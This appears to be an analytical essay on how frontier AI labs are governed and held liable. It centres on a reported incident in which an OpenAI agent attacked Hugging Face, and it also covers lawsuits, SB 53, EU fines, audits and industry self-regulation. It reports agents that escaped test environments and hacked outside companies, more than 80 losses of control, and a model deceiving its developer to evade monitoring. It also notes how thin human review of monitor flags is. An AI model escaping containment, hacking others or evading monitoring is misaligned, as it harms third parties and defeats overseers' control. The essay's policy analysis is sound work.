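A committee at the top of the company might not have known enough to refuse, because it can't act on a warning that engineers haven't recognised. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI learned of the attack itself from Hugging Face.

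This problem is growing as labs give agents more of their work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) finds that senior staff and safety committees still make the important decisions to proceed or stop. But people see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50. An executive who approves a model on this evidence makes the decision, but relies mostly on AI systems' reports of what other AI systems did.

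### Explaining, paying and changing course

OpenAI has published technical and independent reports on the attack. Its spokesperson said that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but he says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish a lot about one accident and little about the others, though a subpoena is meant to take that choice away.

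California wants civil penalties and any profits from the practices it considers risky. The amount OpenAI would pay if it lost is hard to predict, partly because the state's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation and the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the judge counted eighty losses of control, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted a million misled users. Neither sum would automatically compensate Hugging Face, which would have to make its own claim.

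Bonta sued both the operating company and the OpenAI Foundation. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come from charitable assets that Bonta is also supposed to protect. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would avoid this problem and do more to prevent another attack.

Plaintiffs in other cases have also tried to name everyone in OpenAI's chain of command. Florida's June lawsuit over the dangers of ChatGPT named five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally (PPC Land, 2026). A private complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) accuses the nonprofit of betraying its safety mission, one subsidiary of building and selling a defective product, another of profiting from the technology, and Altman of rushing the release. A complicated corporate structure therefore doesn't necessarily hide the people in charge, but it gives their lawyers more chances to argue that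 someone else was responsible.

### If OpenAI had been a division of Alphabet or Microsoft

California could have brought much the same case against Alphabet or Microsoft, because the laws it used apply to any business. In November, four advocacy groups sued independent and embedded labs together under one of those laws, the unfair competition law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups name Anthropic, OpenAI and its Foundation, Google, Meta and two SpaceX AI companies. They didn't name Google DeepMind separately. When a lab is part of a larger company, its parent or a sister company usually appears in court for it.

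Finding the person who made the decision would probably be harder. At Google, a tester's warning would have to pass from the global affairs division to Google DeepMind before it reached Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has the final say there. Sundar Pichai could overrule him, and Alphabet's board would hear about the problem alongside problems in search, advertising and cloud computing. But Pichai could also stop a dangerous test without waiting for a committee or a court. The chief executive of Microsoft could do the same at Microsoft AI.

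In August, Meta, whose AI lab is part of the larger company, disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during tests by Irregular, an outside company it had hired, according to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline. Models from Anthropic, an independent lab, also escaped from an outside evaluator's environment. Whether or not it has a parent company, a lab that hires someone else to run its tests can blame the contractor, although the lab chose the contractor and built the model.

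Victims would be more likely to be paid in full by a rich parent company. A court award of $40 billion would exceed the cash that OpenAI may have left at the end of 2026, but Alphabet earned that much operating profit in less than four months of 2025. The same wealth makes ordinary fines a weaker deterrent, since Alphabet earns $1 billion of operating profit about every three days. But a parent can put a lab in a separate subsidiary, and courts usually don't make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts. Alphabet's money would therefore protect victims only if Alphabet or Google itself were liable.

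The biggest loss would be the Foundation, because without it California's attorney general would have no charity to supervise and no special safety agreement to enforce. He could still sue after an accident, but he would have less power to demand changes beforehand.

### What the law requires of every lab

Some duties apply whatever a lab's structure, while others exist only because of it:

| Duty | Independent labs | Embedded labs | Who can enforce it |
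|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports under California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | California's attorney general |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Yes | Yes | The European Commission |
| Disclosure to public investors | Anthropic, but not yet OpenAI | Through the parent | Securities regulators and investors |
| Balancing profit with a public benefit | Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
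| Using charitable assets for their purpose | OpenAI's Foundation | No | State attorneys general |

SB 53 covers large developers, and the revenue of a lab's parent and sister companies counts toward its size. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control normally qualifies as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, though not in tests designed to provoke this. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody. That would help explain why California relied on older laws when it sued.

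The European Union requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models there to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Because the limit depends on revenue, a large parent company could face a much larger fine than an independent lab. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $140 million for Anthropic, $390 million for OpenAI and, if regulators counted all of Alphabet's sales, $12 billion for Google.

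More states are also preparing to act, and their officials don't need to show that a lab betrayed its mission. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes a new team in the attorney general's office that will protect New Yorkers from harm by AI. In August, fifteen states demanded an explanation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

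### What depends on structure

A listed company must tell investors about problems that would matter to someone deciding whether to buy its shares. An accident that cost $1 billion would equal about 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 but only 0.25% of Alphabet's for 2025, so Anthropic might have to disclose an accident that Alphabet could reasonably leave out. OpenAI has no public shareholders, so it does not publish such disclosures, though its private investors can sue if it deceives them.

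Shareholders can also sue directors who ignore serious risks. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's business depended on safe food, yet its board had no system for overseeing food safety. Anthropic's directors would be in a similar position if they had no system for overseeing the safety of Claude. Alphabet's directors have many businesses to watch, so they could more easily argue that their general oversight was adequate. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* notes that no final Delaware decision has yet applied directors' duty of oversight to AI. Any damages would normally go to the company, not to the people its AI had harmed.

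Anthropic's stock market listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue to enforce its duties as a public benefit corporation. They previously needed a 2% stake, which would be worth about $30 billion at the offer price. They now need only $2 million in stock, or about 24,100 shares, and several investors can combine their holdings to reach that amount. An advocacy group with a few wealthy supporters could bring a case. Winning it would be much harder because, as *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) points out, Delaware's courts haven't defined how directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and its stated public benefit.

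The sources seem to disagree about whether public officials can enforce a lab's mission. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its purpose, while Delaware's can't. Latsonas thinks Delaware's attorney general could sue OpenAI for abandoning its duty to humanity. The most likely explanation is that Delaware's power over OpenAI comes from OpenAI's nonprofit. If so, Delaware has no equivalent power over Anthropic. Nevada had such power over xAI until xAI gave up its benefit corporation status.

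An attorney general's power over a charity is useful only if the official chooses to use it. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025), California Attorney General Bonta said he had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half and won concessions on safety and charitable assets. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations asked him in May 2026 to revisit the agreement, which they thought protected the mission too weakly. Bonta's lawsuit relies on consumer and nuisance law rather than charity law. That may be the stronger case, but an official who approved a structure also has a reason to avoid saying that it failed.

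### Does money always win?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises large technology companies, published Lévesque's report on these questions on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The report compares how Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are structured with what they did. Lévesque (2026) concludes in *Coming Soon* that structure alone doesn't make a lab keep its mission, that special structures "cannot withstand financial pressure", and that selling shares to the public adds to that pressure.

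The record strongly supports the finding about structure alone. OpenAI's nonprofit did not publicly enforce the company's promise to provide computing power for safety research, and Anthropic's trust has never publicly blocked anything.

Lévesque goes too far in claiming that all labs, whatever their structure, end up putting financial interest first. Anthropic refused the Pentagon although it expected refusing to cost it billions of dollars. OpenAI paused training twice while it was short of money. Lévesque could answer that both decisions made commercial sense, since Anthropic won new customers and OpenAI needed to reassure regulators. But if every costly decision counts as a long-term investment, no evidence could show that a lab put safety ahead of money.

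The comparison also can't show that structure makes no difference. All three labs need enormous computing power and compete for the same customers, so they might behave alike because of those pressures. Google DeepMind's case is little evidence of whether special structures survive, since it never had one.

OpenAI's failed attempt to end its nonprofit's control is the most useful case. As one would expect from Lévesque's argument, the nonprofit's directors didn't resist. The structure still helped, because it gave attorneys general a legal power they were willing to use. Lévesque's proposals fit this interpretation, since they rely on securities law, shareholder activism and pressure from civil society to make companies keep their promises.

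### Publishing the name of the person who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every lab to publish answers to three questions:

- Who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for letting it proceed?
- Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

An acceptable answer would name a person, give a date, and include a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone objected. The lab would also have to show that someone had used or tested the power to stop, or admit that nobody had. OpenAI can point to its pauses in 2026. Google can name Kavukcuoglu, but it hasn't published an example of him stopping anything.

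A named person could easily become a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by recording who made the decision, who supplied the evidence and who objected, and by judging the decision rather than its result. Executives judged by results might act like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate low. The public would see a summary of the record, and a supervisor would keep the names of junior staff who had objected.

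The researchers argue that a lab could start keeping such records next week without slowing down or revealing technical secrets, but they underestimate the legal risk. A written record that an executive overruled a warning would be very useful to an attorney general like Bonta, so OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise against creating one voluntarily. A record would also help an executive who had listened to the objections and made a reasonable decision. But labs can't know in advance which kind of record they will have, so most would keep records only if a law or contract required it.

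### Independent audits

An outsider also needs to know whether a lab's published answers are true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check labs' safety claims using confidential information about models, computing power and internal decisions. They define four levels of audit, ranked by how much assurance each gives. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. For now, the researchers want the leading labs to aim for the second-lowest level.

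In January, six months before the Hugging Face attack, Brundage and colleagues published their plan, which recommended auditing models that a company uses only internally. An audit limited to OpenAI's released products could have missed the danger in its test environment.

An audit of an embedded lab can miss relevant work done elsewhere in the parent company. An auditor who examined only Google DeepMind, for example, would miss the testers in global affairs and the teams that connect Gemini to email and search. Independent labs have a similar problem with suppliers, since much of Anthropic's computing takes place in data centres owned by Amazon and Google. In both cases, the auditor would need permission to follow a model outside the lab.

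Auditors also need protection from the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between labs and audit firms, and use standard terms that stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one Congress set up for accountants after Enron collapsed. Even a very good auditor can only report a problem, so a board, a regulator or a court still has to act on it.

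### Could the labs supervise one another?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body together. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes it as a national structure through which the leading companies would govern themselves. The labs know the technology better than most officials do and could agree on tests much faster than Congress could write them.

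The obvious objection is that the companies would oversee themselves. If they choose its leaders, pay its staff and can leave when they dislike a ruling, the body will struggle to refuse a launch that all three want. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the proposals of five large developers and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules". Vague standards would suit the companies best, because each could claim to meet them.

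Financial ties also make these three companies poor supervisors of one another. If the body stopped a Claude model, for instance, Google would lose money on its Anthropic shares but might gain customers for Gemini. Outsiders could reasonably suspect Google's motives whichever way it voted.

Industry bodies can become real regulators. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and became binding only later, through legislation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Demis Hassabis has suggested as a model for AI, can fine American brokerages and ban people from the industry. It has these powers because nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to it, and because a federal agency approves its rules. A lab that disliked the decisions of a similar body for AI could leave unless Congress made membership compulsory.
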